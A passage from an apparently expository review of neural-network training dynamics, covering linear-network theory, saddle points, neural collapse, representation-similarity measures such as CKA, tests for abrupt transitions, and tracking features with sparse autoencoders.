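The hidden layer changes on the same schedule. Along each mode, an item's activation is $\sqrt{a}$ times its entry in the item pattern. At 1.8T, cat and dog are 0.54 apart in the hidden layer, while cat and car are 1.89 apart. By the end of training, the distances are 1.68 and 2.21. So when a mode rises quickly, the representation also changes quickly, and the classes that the mode separates move apart.

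In this theory, the data determine the strengths, which in turn determine the order of learning. Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small random weights and found that individual hidden units differed, but the similarities between items were nearly identical. When the starting weights were large, the similarities differed too. Two runs on the same data from small starting weights should therefore make much the same early errors, and those errors would add nothing to a forecast of later features made from the data alone.

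### Salmon that fly

Saxe and colleagues use an example with four living things: canary, salmon, oak and rose. All of them grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own. Each property is coded as 1 if present and 0 if absent. During training, the network's estimate that a salmon can fly rises and then falls back to zero, although no training example links salmon with flight. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation and compare it to young children's belief that worms have bones.

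The network learns broad categories first because the modes that represent them are stronger. Its output for "salmon can fly" is the sum of contributions from a mode common to all four items, a mode that separates animals from plants, and a mode that separates birds from fish. At full strength these contribute +0.25, +0.25 and −0.5, which add up to zero. The first two modes are stronger, so they are learned earlier. Until the third is learned, the network's estimate moves towards 0.5 for both the salmon and the canary, because it has in effect learned that half of the animals can fly but not which ones.

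The total error over all items and properties never increases while this happens. Gradient descent reduces the total as fast as it can, and doing so temporarily produces a mistake about salmon. The mistake lasts longer when the strengths of the two modes are further apart. In a network with one weight matrix, this mistake doesn't occur, because all the contributions grow in proportion and every estimate moves straight towards its final value.

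Some fine categories never arrive at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of $K_o$ items that share $K_f$ features, hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ features of random noise. Whether the network finds it depends on

$$C = \mathrm{SNR}\times\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}},$$

where SNR compares how much more often the features occur inside the category with how much they vary outside it. Below $C = 1$ the network does not learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 features scores 1.26 and is learnable, while one of 30 items sharing 30 features scores 0.71 and disappears in the noise.

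### Saddle points and nonlinear networks

The exact solution requires slow learning, small starting weights of similar strength in both layers, modes that are nearly unmixed at the start, and uncorrelated inputs. The network must also begin with no knowledge of the task, which BERT did not in the DBPedia test. Image classifiers break most of these conditions. They are nonlinear, they usually minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error, and their inputs are correlated because photographs resemble one another.

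The formula is accurate within its conditions. Saxe and colleagues confirmed it by simulation, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) reports near-exact agreement on a similar hierarchy of living things. Both checks used linear networks, so they test the algebra but not whether it is relevant to photographs. Some evidence that it is relevant comes from an older simulation that Saxe and colleagues reproduce, in which a nonlinear network with several layers learned about animals and plants. The network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual items last.

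Saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some direction, can be used to extend the theory. In the four-item example, the network is at a saddle when every weight is zero, because each layer's gradient is a multiple of the other layer's weights. It is at another when it has learned the broad mode perfectly and the fine modes are still at zero. Half the summed squared error is 8 at the first saddle and 2 at the second. A network that starts with small weights passes close to each saddle in turn, so its loss curve alternates between plateaus and drops.

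Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, found the same arrangement in a much wider class of networks. If a narrow network is at the best solution it can reach and gains a hidden unit whose weights are all zero, then for common types of unit the gradient is zero for both the new unit and the old ones. Each solution of the narrower network therefore gives the wider one a point where the gradient is zero. This point is generally a saddle, because the extra unit could reduce the loss if its weights moved away from zero. They also prove that certain relations between weights, such as two units being copies of each other, persist once they hold. A network in such a state behaves like a narrower one until something breaks the relation.

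For linear layers, Zhang and colleagues calculated how much the other modes have grown when the strongest one leaves a saddle. If the starting weights have size $\varepsilon$, the other modes' weights have only reached about $\varepsilon^{1-s_2/s_1}$ by the time the strongest mode's weights have grown to about 1, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two highest strengths. In the four-item example, $a_0 = 0.001$ corresponds to starting weights of about 0.03. The formula then gives about 0.13 for the fine modes, and the exact learning curve gives 0.14.

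In this account, training moves from simple functions, which need few units, to complex ones, which need more. Linear networks add independent directions one at a time, networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) add kinks, convolutional networks add image filters, and attention models add heads. In a simplified attention model, Zhang and colleagues traced the separate stages to differences between units in their random starting weights, so the order does not always come from the data. Runs on the same data could therefore differ more than they would under the linear theory. With other starting weights, the same architectures can learn smoothly, without stages.

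Proofs for deep nonlinear networks mostly stop at the first saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, show that the best way out of this saddle favours a single direction. In layer $\ell$, the leading direction is stronger than any other by a factor of at least $\ell^{1/4}$, or at least two at layer 16, which is a bias towards simplicity but hardly a clean separation. Other researchers have observed several plateaus in deep ReLU networks, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that proving saddle-to-saddle learning over a whole training run is an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

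Not every network learns features in stages. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with smooth units and a single output number. Even when the target contained several features, all of them left the first saddle together, in proportions that the target and the inputs had fixed beforehand. This is less surprising given the linear theory, where a single output means that the correlation matrix has one row and therefore only one mode. Stages of the kind in the four-item example need several outputs, which a classifier has.

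Rawal and DeWeese also calculated how long the first plateau lasts. Its length depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. With two such layers, the plateau's length grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, as in the linear theory. Halving the starting weights doubles the length with three such layers and quadruples it with four. Networks can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to small starting weights.

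### Class labels carry no hierarchy

The four-item example gets its hierarchy from its outputs, since cat and dog share three properties. In an image classifier, the similarity that makes the network learn broad groups first has to come from the pictures, because the targets are one-hot class labels. Cat is (1, 0, 0, 0) and dog is (0, 1, 0, 0), so a cat's label is exactly as different from a dog's as from a van's. If the inputs were one-hot as well, the correlation matrix would have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Every mode would then have a strength of 1, and the network would learn all distinctions at the same time.

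Swapping the inputs and targets in the example shows that this is enough. The five property values become the input, as a crude stand-in for a photograph, and the class label becomes the target. The correlation matrix is the transpose of the old table, so the strengths are still 3.46, 1.41 and 1.41. The inputs are now correlated with one another, which changes the final value of each mode but not its early growth rate of $2s/T$. Starting from the same $a_0$, the broad mode reaches half its final value at about 0.82T and the fine modes at about 2.32T. Between those times, the network separates animals from vehicles, although neither category has a label. A cat scores close to 0.25 for both "cat" and "dog" and close to −0.25 for both "car" and "van".

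Inputs may matter even more in networks of ReLU units. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how these units come to represent variables along separate directions. In its analysis, they depend much more on how the inputs are arranged, and much less on how the targets are, than units whose response levels off at both ends.

### Neural collapse

If the labels make all classes equally different from one another, a network trained for long enough might end up representing them that way too. Papyan, Han and Donoho observed this in 2020 and named it neural collapse. When training continues after a classifier gets every training example right, the activations in the last layer before the output converge on a single point for each class, the class average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, also become equally long and equally far apart. For $K$ classes, the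 cosine of the angle between any two of them is $-1/(K-1)$. With four classes the cosine is −1/3, and the averages sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so cat is as far from dog as from van.

The usual mathematical explanation treats the last-layer activations as numbers that training can set freely, whatever the input pictures, so the labels are the only part of the data that enters the loss. If every class has equally many examples, swapping the labels "dog" and "van" changes nothing, so the best arrangement of the activations has to be symmetrical. The explanation deliberately leaves out the inputs, which gave the classifier its hierarchy in the turned-around example.

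In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested whether labels, images or both shape a network's representation. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five by pairing them without regard to meaning (aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships and deer with lorries), then trained ResNet-18 on the merged labels. Cats and ships would be indistinguishable in the representation if only the labels shaped it, while there would be ten clusters if only the images did.

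Both the pictures and the labels influenced the representation, and the influence of the pictures appeared first. Yang and colleagues measured the average distance between each pair of original classes during training. Examples of the same original class drew together early, and the two original classes in each merged class drew together only later. In the opposite experiment, they split every class at random into two to make twenty labels. The representation again formed ten clusters before it formed twenty. Since neither set of labels contained ten classes, the early clusters must have come from the pictures. The experiments provide less evidence about broad groups, because Yang and colleagues did not test whether animals separated from vehicles before cats separated from dogs.

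By the standard measures, the five merged classes had collapsed, but each still consisted of two distinct clusters, even after 1,000 epochs. To test how much information about the original classes survived, Yang and colleagues compressed the activations to two dimensions, used a clustering algorithm to divide each merged class in two, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten labels. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes of the CIFAR-10 test set, which matches an ordinary ResNet-18. However, the clustering algorithm was given the number of clusters in each merged class. The result also shows only that the information was still present, in differences that had become tiny compared with the distances between merged classes.

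### Similarity that appears and then fades

Language models pose the same puzzle. A long passage of text rarely occurs twice in training, so it effectively has a single correct next word and a one-hot target. Language models still learn that "Mary broke the" should be followed by a word for a rigid object of moderate size. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) looked for the source of such knowledge by training small transformers on three invented languages whose hidden categories they knew exactly.

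The simplest language combines two colours with four shapes, giving eight labels such as "red circle". Each of its 800 inputs consists of a unique identity number, a shade of the colour and a variant of the shape, such as "768, dark red, small circle". The label for a red circle is no more similar to the label for a red square than to the label for a blue star.

Zhao and colleagues recorded the last-layer similarity of every pair of inputs at each epoch and correlated these values with two templates. In the semantic template, a pair scores 2, 1 or 0 according to how many attributes the two inputs share. In the collapse template, a pair scores 1 if the labels are identical and 0 otherwise. Correlation with the semantic template rose early in training, to nearly 1 in some models, and then declined. Correlation with the collapse template kept rising through most of the 10,000 epochs. The largest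 models showed both effects most strongly, so limited network capacity alone does not explain the early grouping.

The two templates overlap because inputs with the same label also share both attributes. With eight equally common labels, the templates correlate at 0.71, so even a completely collapsed network would score 0.71 on the semantic template. The correlation curves for all pairs therefore can't show on their own whether the network places different labels closer together when they share an attribute. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. The semantic correlation still rose early and fell later, so for a while a red circle did lie closer to a red square than to a blue star.

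The other two languages are closer to real ones. In one, the categories of the subject and verb together determine the object, and some verb categories are far more common than others. In the other, brackets mark a sentence's tree structure, and a word's position in the tree decides whether it determines the category of the last word. The pattern was similar in both, but semantic structure faded less completely. In the language with brackets, it peaked later, and the narrowest networks kept much of it to the end of training.

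To find out what the effect requires, Zhao and colleagues reduced the model to little more than an average of word vectors, rescaled to a fixed length. The similarity still appeared early and faded later, even though this model has no attention and no depth. They prove, under conditions on the starting weights, that its first step of gradient descent moves the representation towards the semantic template, and that its best possible solution is the collapsed one. Without the rescaling, the semantic arrangement is permanent. The linear network in the four-item example also keeps its semantic arrangement, with cat still nearer to dog than to car in its hidden layer at the end of training. Small starting weights and structured inputs can account for the early hierarchy, but explaining its later disappearance requires something more, such as rescaling.

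Zhao and colleagues present their result as resolving Yang's, with semantic structure as a passing phase before full collapse, but the two experiments measured different things. Yang and colleagues found small differences surviving within a single label, while Zhao and colleagues tracked the similarity between labels, so both results can hold for the same network. Training length also differs, since 10,000 passes over 800 inputs is far more than image classifiers usually get. The WordNet hierarchy fades only partially in ResNet-50, as one would expect if training stopped partway. Language models normally see most of their text only once, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the fading happens under those conditions.

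## Measuring how much a representation changes between checkpoints

The linear theory gives the state of the hidden layer at every moment of training. With a real network, researchers have to compare saved checkpoints. They run a fixed set of pictures through every checkpoint, without random cropping or other augmentation, and record one layer's activation matrix. They then calculate a similarity score between neighbouring checkpoints and apply a rule to decide which changes count as abrupt. Each of these choices can hide a real jump or produce a false one.

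### Centred kernel alignment

Simply subtracting one matrix from the other would be misleading. If two units swapped roles between checkpoints, nearly every row would change even though the layer held the same information. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the most common scores, avoids this by comparing the relationships between pictures. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two matrices after subtracting each unit's average over the pictures. Then

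$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between two tables, each of which lists how similar the activations are for every pair of pictures. The score is 1 when the two tables are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated.

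CKA stays at 1 if the units change order, the whole representation rotates, a unit's activations all shift by a constant, or every activation grows by the same factor. It drops if only some of the units grow, so rescaling a single ReLU unit would lower CKA even when its outgoing weights compensate.

The four-item linear network shows how these properties affect the search for jumps. Its hidden layer carries each mode with strength $a_k$, and the formula reduces to

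$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_k a_k a'_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k a_k'^2}},$$

where $a_k$ and $a'_k$ are the strengths at the two checkpoints. With every mode starting at 0.001 and a checkpoint every half $T$, the scores are:

| Interval | Broad mode, share learned | Fine modes, share learned | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5T | 0% to 1% | 0% to 0.3% | 0.715 |
| 0.5T to 1.0T | 1% to 23% | 0.3% to 1% | 0.989 |
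| 1.0T to 1.5T | 23% to 90% | 1% to 5% | 1.000 |
| 1.5T to 2.0T | 90% to 100% | 5% to 17% | 0.998 |
| 2.0T to 2.5T | 100% | 17% to 45% | 0.987 |
| 2.5T to 3.0T | 100% | 45% to 77% | 0.987 |

The outputs change most between 1.0T and 1.5T, but CKA detects no change because the distances between all four items roughly double and CKA ignores a uniform change of scale. The lowest CKA score comes in the first interval, when the network has learned 1% or less of everything. The items start out equally far apart, and by 0.5T the split between animals and vehicles dominates the activations, although they are still tiny. CKA therefore detects this split long before it shows up in the outputs between 1.0T and 1.5T.

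Fine distinctions also have little effect on the score. Between 1.5T and the end of training, the network learns nearly everything that separates cat from dog and car from van, yet CKA between the checkpoints is still 0.88. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA depends on the singular values of both representations, which measure the strength of their main directions. The broad mode is the strongest direction here, so it dominates the score.

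Before CKA, researchers mostly used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of units in each representation that correlate as strongly as possible. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022) describes two refinements, SVCCA and PWCCA, that gave more weight to the important directions because the original method was sensitive to small disturbances. CKA replaced all three after it did better at matching corresponding layers in different networks. According to *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), SVCCA ignores any invertible linear transformation, whereas CKA does not. A measure that ignores all such transformations can miss changes during training. In the four-item network, plain canonical correlation would show no change from start to finish,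 because the hidden layer contains the same three directions throughout and only their strengths change.

### Too few pictures and a few outliers

CKA can also be high for representations that have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that the score approaches 1, even for random matrices, as the number of units grows relative to the number of pictures. For two unrelated random matrices with $p$ units and $n$ pictures, the expected score is about $p/(p+n)$. A layer with 512 units would therefore score about 0.56 by chance on a test set of 400 pictures, and about 0.05 on one of 10,000. A debiased version of CKA removes this effect and can take values from −1 to 1.

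*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared pairs of trained models on ImageNet and found that most versions of CKA became stable at about ten pictures per class, or 10,000 in all. A version that focuses on near neighbours was still slightly more variable with 30,000.

A few pictures can also dominate the score. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) tests similarity scores by disturbing 2% of the points in a representation, which should leave a score close to 1. One of its two test sets is 1,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube. If 2% of such points all moved ten units in one direction, about three and a half times the typical distance between points, the formula for linear CKA would give roughly 0.28. The paper instead proposes scores based on the ranking of distances, because the proportion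 of outliers limits how much such a score can change, no matter how far the outliers move.

A sudden dip in CKA between checkpoints may come from a few unusual images. Recomputing the score on several random halves of the test set takes little compute and helps check for this. Even when the dip is reliable, researchers can't tell from it which features changed. For that they use crosscoders, models that learn one set of features for several checkpoints at once.

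### Comparing a layer with itself over 4,000 epochs

*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* compares each layer's representations at every pair of epochs from a large set. Sharon and Dar trained ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 for 4,000 epochs, mainly on CIFAR-10, and plotted the CKA scores as a heat map with time on both axes. A period in which the representation changes little appears as a light block on the diagonal, and a quick change appears as a boundary between blocks. Most runs used a small constant learning rate, so learning-rate cuts cannot explain the boundaries in those runs.

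Sharon and Dar relate the blocks to three phases of training. The network first learns general patterns, then memorises mislabelled or unusual pictures, and then keeps changing after it fits the training data perfectly. The boundaries between blocks were sharper in the vision transformer than in ResNet-18, and came at the same time in most of the transformer's layers. In ResNet-18, only some layers, including the first convolutional layer and the network's last block, had blocks that matched the phases. Boundaries were sharper with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

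The evidence that blocks line up with phases is weaker for the first boundary than for the second. Sharon and Dar placed the first boundary by hand, guided by the heat maps, so some agreement with the heat maps was inevitable. They placed the second where the training error fell below 0.001, a criterion that does not depend on CKA.

The heat maps also have a logarithmic epoch axis, which can make slow change look sudden. Suppose a representation approaches its final state smoothly and has covered a share $1-e^{-t/300}$ of the distance by epoch $t$. It moves fastest at the start and then slows down. At epochs 3, 30, 300 and 3,000, which are equally spaced on a logarithmic axis, it has covered 1%, 10%, 63% and 100% of the distance. Plotted on that axis, the curve is flat, then steep, then flat again, and a heat map would show two blocks. The comparison between the two architectures is safer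 because both sets of heat maps have the same kind of axis. However, a sharp boundary late in training may still span hundreds of epochs.

A second measure in the same study supports the idea that memorisation changes the layers. Sharon and Dar compared the regions of input space that their linear probes assigned to each class at different epochs. In the deeper layers, these regions tended to break into smaller pieces while the network memorised unusual pictures, then stabilised once it fitted the training data.

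### Class separability and the 5% rule

CKA uses no labels, whereas class separability depends on them. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{Sep}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)}{\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)+\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}(S_B)=\sum_c n_c\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared distances from each class average $\mu_c$ to the overall average $\mu$, weighted by the number of pictures $n_c$ in the class. $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)$ is the sum of squared distances from each picture to its class average. If these sums are 20 and 80, separability is $20/(20+80)=0.20$.

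The measure pools all the classes, so it doesn't show whether a layer is separating cats from dogs or only animals from vehicles. In the four-item network at 1.8T, the split between animals and vehicles accounts for 92% of the variance between class averages. Separability also has a chance level of about $(K-1)/(N-1)$ for $K$ classes and $N$ pictures, because even the averages of small random groups differ. With 1,000 pictures, the chance level is about 0.01 for 10 classes and 0.20 for 200.

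Jithendrakumar counted transitions in 75 runs, using ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers. Each network had already trained on ImageNet, and he fine-tuned it for 50 epochs on a new dataset. The transitions therefore occurred while networks adapted existing features, which may differ from how features first form. He measured separability on 1,000 training pictures, and his 5% rule recorded a transition if, in any of the four blocks of layers,

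$$\frac{|S^{(t)}-S^{(t-1)}|}{S^{(0)}}>0.05,$$

where $S^{(0)}$ is the reading before fine-tuning and $t-1$ refers to the previous reading, five epochs earlier. Jithendrakumar then correlated the number of transitions in each run with its final test accuracy. CIFAR-10-C is a set of corrupted pictures on which he tested networks fine-tuned on ordinary CIFAR-10.

| Test set | Runs | Correlation of accuracy with transition count | Correlation of accuracy with number of layers |
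|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | −0.84 | −0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | −0.87 | −0.86 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 | −0.45 | −0.87 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 15 | −0.19 | −0.31 |

Only the first two correlations with the transition count are statistically significant. The number of layers, which is known before training starts, predicts accuracy better than the transition count on three of the four test sets and about as well on the other. When only runs of the same architecture are compared, the count has no significant effect on accuracy on any of the test sets.

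The count also depends heavily on the threshold and the baseline. Suppose five readings from one layer are 0.200, 0.215, 0.222, 0.260 and 0.262. As percentages of the first reading, the steps are 7.5%, 3.5%, 19% and 1%, so two count as transitions at a threshold of 5% and one at 10%. If the same steps started from 0.400, they would be 3.75%, 1.75%, 9.5% and 0.5%, and only one would count at 5%. The same absolute changes can therefore produce more transitions in a layer with low initial separability. Jithendrakumar does not report the starting values, so different baselines could explain some of the difference between the architectures' counts.

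He did not repeat the analysis with other thresholds. As a partial check, he notes that rank correlations gave similar results. These depend only on the order of the runs, so any threshold that preserves the order would lead to the same conclusion. But a new threshold can change the order. A second layer with readings of 0.200, 0.212, 0.224, 0.236 and 0.248 rises by 0.012 each time, or 5% to 6%, so it has four transitions at a threshold of 5% and none at 10%. It has more transitions than the first layer at the lower threshold and fewer at the higher one, although only the second layer changes at a steady rate. Counts near 8 out of about ten intervals, which are typical of the two larger networks, therefore need not reflect abrupt change.

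The study is a single-author preprint without public code or data. Its saved records do not include the separability readings, so testing other thresholds would require new training runs. Its method can log how much class structure changes during fine-tuning with little overhead. The study does not show that sudden changes reduce accuracy, since no experiment altered the number of transitions and measured the effect.

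### Loops among the filters

A very different measure is based on detecting loops. Each 3×3 filter that a convolutional network slides across a picture is a list of nine numbers, and therefore a point in nine-dimensional space. Earlier work had found that the points for trained filters gather around circles. In *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026) tried to find when these circles form.

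The method connects points that lie within some distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. Loops appear and later fill in, and the range of distances over which a loop exists is its lifetime, $\ell_i$. Persistent entropy measures how evenly the total lifetime is spread:

$$\mathrm{PE}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\ell_i}{\sum_j \ell_j}.$$

Four equally long-lived loops have an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. One loop with 97% of the total lifetime and three with 1% each have an entropy of about 0.17. A fall in entropy therefore means that a few loops have come to account for most of the total lifetime. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues prove that if many loops each have at least a certain share in one period, and a few have nearly all of it in another, the entropies of the two periods differ by at least a calculable amount.

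They trained 100 networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 60 on CIFAR-10, and every 100 iterations they pooled the filters from all the networks trained on the same dataset. In the first layer of the MNIST networks, many loops shared the total at iteration 100, and one dominated after iteration 500. A second large loop appeared from about iteration 6,000, when test accuracy had already reached 99%. The second layer instead went from a few dominant loops to many. On CIFAR-10, a few loops dominated the first layer only from about iteration 11,100, after test accuracy had levelled off, so the filters were still reorganising while accuracy barely changed.

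The paper describes both changes as sharp, which fits MNIST better than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the period between the two regimes lasts from iteration 500 to 11,100, more than half of the 20,000 iterations, and the entropy falls gradually. The theorem guarantees a difference between the two regimes but does not establish how quickly the network moves from one to the other. The later onset on CIFAR-10 may be due to the optimizer as well as the images, since those networks were trained with SGD and the MNIST networks with Adam.

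Pooling makes it hard to apply the result to a single network. A first layer trained on MNIST has 64 filters, while the pooled set has 6,400, and a circle in the pooled set may not exist in any single network. The researchers also chose a minimum lifetime for each layer by inspection and tuned the other thresholds to maximise the separation between regimes. The method examines weights, not activations, so it can't directly show when the network began to represent cats differently from dogs. The researchers acknowledge that it would also miss a change that leaves the shares of the loops the same.

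### Smooth changes that look sudden

When checkpoints are far apart, a gradual change can look sudden. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured how much better public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, predict a random sequence the second time it appears. The advantage was 0.022 nats (natural-log units of loss) after 1.07 billion tokens of training text, and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint examined, at about 2.1 billion tokens. The gap between these checkpoints is about as long as all the training before it, and the two measurements can't show whether the advantage rose steadily across the gap or jumped within a small part of it.

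All-or-nothing scores have a similar effect even with dense checkpoints. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is $q^{10}$:

| Accuracy per token | Chance of ten correct tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 0.107 |
| 0.90 | 0.349 |
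| 0.95 | 0.599 |

Accuracy per token can rise at a constant rate while the score for whole answers stays near zero for most of that time and then rises sharply. Howe lists such artefacts among the hazards of monitoring and cites the best-known paper about them, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023). A classifier's top-choice accuracy has a milder version of the same problem.

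### Testing whether a jump is real

A sound procedure starts with evenly spaced checkpoints, close enough together that several fall within the change. If halving the spacing splits one large step into two steps half the size, the change was probably gradual at that scale. The learning-rate schedule also needs checking, because cuts in the learning rate can produce steps like those in GRAPHIC's accuracy and modularity curves.

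Several runs with different seeds, which set the random starting weights and data order, show whether a jump is typical. It is best to examine the runs separately before averaging them. If ten runs each jump at a different time, their average rises smoothly. If only one of the ten makes a large jump, the average can show a small jump that the other nine runs lack.

Identifying an abrupt change also requires a null distribution, which describes how large a step would appear without one. This distribution should be for the largest step in a whole run, because testing each interval separately gives too many false positives. If a steady run has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold in any one interval, and the intervals are independent, the chance of at least one false jump among 100 intervals is $1-0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. To estimate the distribution, one can fit a smooth curve to the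 readings, add random noise as large as the variation between repeated measurements, and record the largest step in each of a thousand artificial runs. A real step larger than 95% of those values is unlikely to come from smooth change and noise alone, although this conclusion depends on how much the fitted curve can bend.

Two measures can catch changes that either would miss alone, provided they ignore different properties of the representation. CKA and class separability both ignore the overall scale of the activations, so both could miss the rise of the broad mode in the four-item network between 1.0T and 1.5T. Adding the average distance between classes, in the layer's own units, would reveal it. If only one measure jumps, the properties it ignores or exaggerates may explain why. If an internal measure and a behavioural one jump in the same interval across seeds, the change is much less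 likely to be an artefact of either measure.

### Early warnings and false alarms

A detector that works during training would be more useful than one that finds jumps afterwards. In *From density matrices to phase transitions in deep learning*, Hennick and Corlouer (2026) propose one that uses losses instead of activations. They record the loss on each of a chosen set of examples at regular intervals. They then calculate how strongly these losses fluctuate together over a sliding window of recent training steps, which gives a covariance matrix with one row and one column per example. The idea is that a new skill affects many examples at once, so their losses should begin to move together before the skill works well enough to lower the average loss.

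The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix give the size of each independent pattern of fluctuation. The warning signal is their variance, which Hennick and Corlouer call the spectral heat capacity. A second number, the participation ratio, estimates how many patterns are active:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the losses of four examples fluctuate independently and equally, the eigenvalues might be 1, 1, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0 and a participation ratio of 4. If the losses instead rose and fell identically, the eigenvalues would be 4, 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of 3 and a participation ratio of 1.

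Hennick and Corlouer tested the signal in deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads (attention heads that let a language model continue a repeated sequence) and emergent misalignment, where narrow training on harmful examples leads a language model to behave badly in other areas too. They report that it gave early warning in all four settings with almost no tuning. It also takes little compute, since it requires only the losses on a fixed set of examples.

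In all these cases, the researchers already knew that a transition would occur and could choose suitable examples. The signal can't detect a new skill if none of the examples depends on it. A slowly developing skill may also make many losses fall together, so a rise in the signal alone does not show that the coming change will be abrupt. Howe objects that the preprint reports no lead times, false-alarm rate or comparison with simpler signals. Estimating the false-alarm rate would require runs in which no transition occurs.

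Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings but different seeds on an artificial language in which sequences repeat, and all of them developed induction heads. He also trained 15 transformers that could not develop them. Ten of these were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer, which is too few for an induction head. As a warning signal, he used the formation of a previous-token head, an attention head that attends to the token just before the current one and that induction heads build on.

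The previous-token head crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps before the model could copy repeated sequences, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The 30 runs crossed it in almost exactly the same order as they learned to copy (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss matched the order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Unlike the head's crossing time, the slight improvement in copying before the main rise did not predict when that rise would happen (rank correlation −0.03).

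None of the blocked runs set off a false alarm until Howe built a language in which looking one token back is useful in itself. In that language, previous-token heads formed in all ten blocked runs, and all ten set off false alarms. Also requiring a small improvement in copying at the same checkpoint removed the false alarms. The combined rule gave no false alarms across all 33 blocked runs in the project, though that is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

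Howe also froze his forecasting rule before training new networks. The rule predicted that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was correct for all 10 new seeds with a wider model and sparser repetition, and for 9 of 10 in a new language. Halving the learning rate then made the gap 2.27 times as long, so the rule would have failed there. A proportional rule did better. Copying appeared at about 1.19 times the alarm step, and a range around that figure, fixed in advance, covered all five new runs at another learning rate.

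These tests are much stricter than a plot of one curve with a spike, but they cover only one skill in very small models, and researchers had already identified a precursor of that skill. Howe tried to predict grokking without a known precursor, using a signal computed without labels from the spectrum of the network's internal activity. The signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a fresh test it raised false alarms on runs that never generalised. Howe concluded that it had mostly detected his own changes to the training procedure.

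## Following individual features from checkpoint to checkpoint

To find out which features change when a layer's CKA score dips, researchers need a list of the layer's features at each checkpoint and a way to match the same feature across lists. Nearly all such work uses language models.

### Why separately trained autoencoders are hard to match

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a code $z$, which has one number per feature, and then rebuilds the activation from the code:

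$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of the code to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ and keeps the code sparse, either by adding a penalty for active features or by allowing only a fixed number to be active at once. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

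Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint and pairing up features that point in similar directions can mislead, because each autoencoder's random starting weights affect which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features from different random seeds on the same layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model. Only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. If the autoencoders had come from two different checkpoints, it would have been easy to mistake the other 70% for features that training had created or destroyed.

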